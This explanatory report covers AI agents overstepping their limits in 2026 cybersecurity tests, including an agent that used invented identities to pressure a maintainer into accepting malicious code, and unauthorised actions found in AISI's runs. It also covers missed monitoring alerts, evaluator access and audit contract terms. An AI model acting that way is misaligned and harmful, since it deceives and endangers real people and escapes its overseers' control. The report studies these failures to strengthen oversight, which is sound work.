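OpenAI's safeguards were outside METR's remit, so the public account of OpenAI's alerts comes mainly from the company. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and learned that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop the test.

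A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity made an internal server unavailable. Staff found that someone had taken control of the server. They then shut it down and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, and connected it to the breach the next day.

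Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

A test that measured only miss rates would count the alert of 27 June as a success, because the tool flagged the agents' activity 11 days before the events that led to the breach. The weakness was in what happened after people looked at it. The email monitor's log should therefore show who read each alert, what they decided and when they told someone with the authority to stop the agent.

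OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, including the claim that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident. METR's work also informed OpenAI's report, so the two aren't independent sources where they agree.

### AISI's investigation of its own tests

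Outside evaluators can also lose control of the models they test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and, as a trusted testing partner, had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

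AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

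As at OpenAI, general security monitoring detected the unauthorised behaviour, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has since said it will introduce monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

METR's investigation was independent of OpenAI but could examine only what OpenAI gave it. AISI presumably had full access to its own records and could discuss its own monitoring failure, but it was investigating itself. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, provided some outside confirmation by agreeing that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope.

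Neither investigation could fully explain the behaviour. AISI couldn't tell when its agent understood that its actions were affecting real people, and described the evidence as mixed. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

The Decoder reports that METR has proposed fuller investigations, which would also establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks these could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through narrower inquiries.

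AISI's experience is also relevant to the argument about access. Apollo is right that evaluators need versions of models with fewer safeguards, but these versions can also do damage when evaluators use them. A developer could reasonably require evaluators to run a working monitor of their own before giving them such a model.

### Laws and pledges

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind most AI agents. Under Article 91, it can require a model's provider to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. It can fine providers that refuse.

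These evaluations focus on the model. If a developer relies on a monitor to control a model's risks, the Commission could probably request information about that monitor too. The Commission's power over model providers doesn't give it access to the logs of a firm that only rents a model to send emails.

Outside review in the United States depends largely on companies' promises until 2028, when annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but nobody had settled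 who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or how they would report.

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a removal. These terms are much better than those METR had for its report on the Hugging Face incident.

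Only METR has the highest level of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Accenture, another evaluator, is a more questionable choice. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough that this income may not make it dependent, but a group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

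METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November about how quickly the company's models were improving, not how well it monitors them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report was separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. The report still shows what greater access can reveal. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, concluded that the public version understated how much development was speeding up.

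Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. That may well be true of training methods, but it would be a weaker reason for withholding a monitor's miss rate or the hours when it was switched off.

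OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the access Altman promised, though the terms he quotes include access to monitoring systems. An obvious first task for the assessors is to check OpenAI's fixes for the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in their pilot review.

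Outside reviewers learn less from access to a system if employees are afraid to explain it to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is correct, an access agreement should specify what staff may tell reviewers and protect staff who share that information.

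### What a client could ask for

These laws and pledges mostly concern the companies that develop the largest models. A client of the document agent's firm would have to obtain access by contract, which could give the client's reviewer the right to:

1. submit a fixed number of test emails to the monitor each month;
2. receive hourly checkpoints, read the log entries about the client's own emails and run agreed queries on the rest;
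3. read unredacted monitor inputs on the firm's premises when a query reveals a problem;
4. question the staff who handle alerts;
5. report the findings to the client, with any redactions marked and limited to categories named in the contract.

The contract should also cover the first hours after an incident. Once the firm learns of a possible leak, it should suspend the automatic deletion of logs, ask the mail host and model provider to keep their copies, and send the client a fresh checkpoint. It should keep the exact versions of the agent and monitor available for testing in isolation. If the provider can withdraw the model at short notice, the firm should ask in advance for continued access during investigations. Otherwise, the reviewer may be able to read what the agent wrote but not test why it acted.
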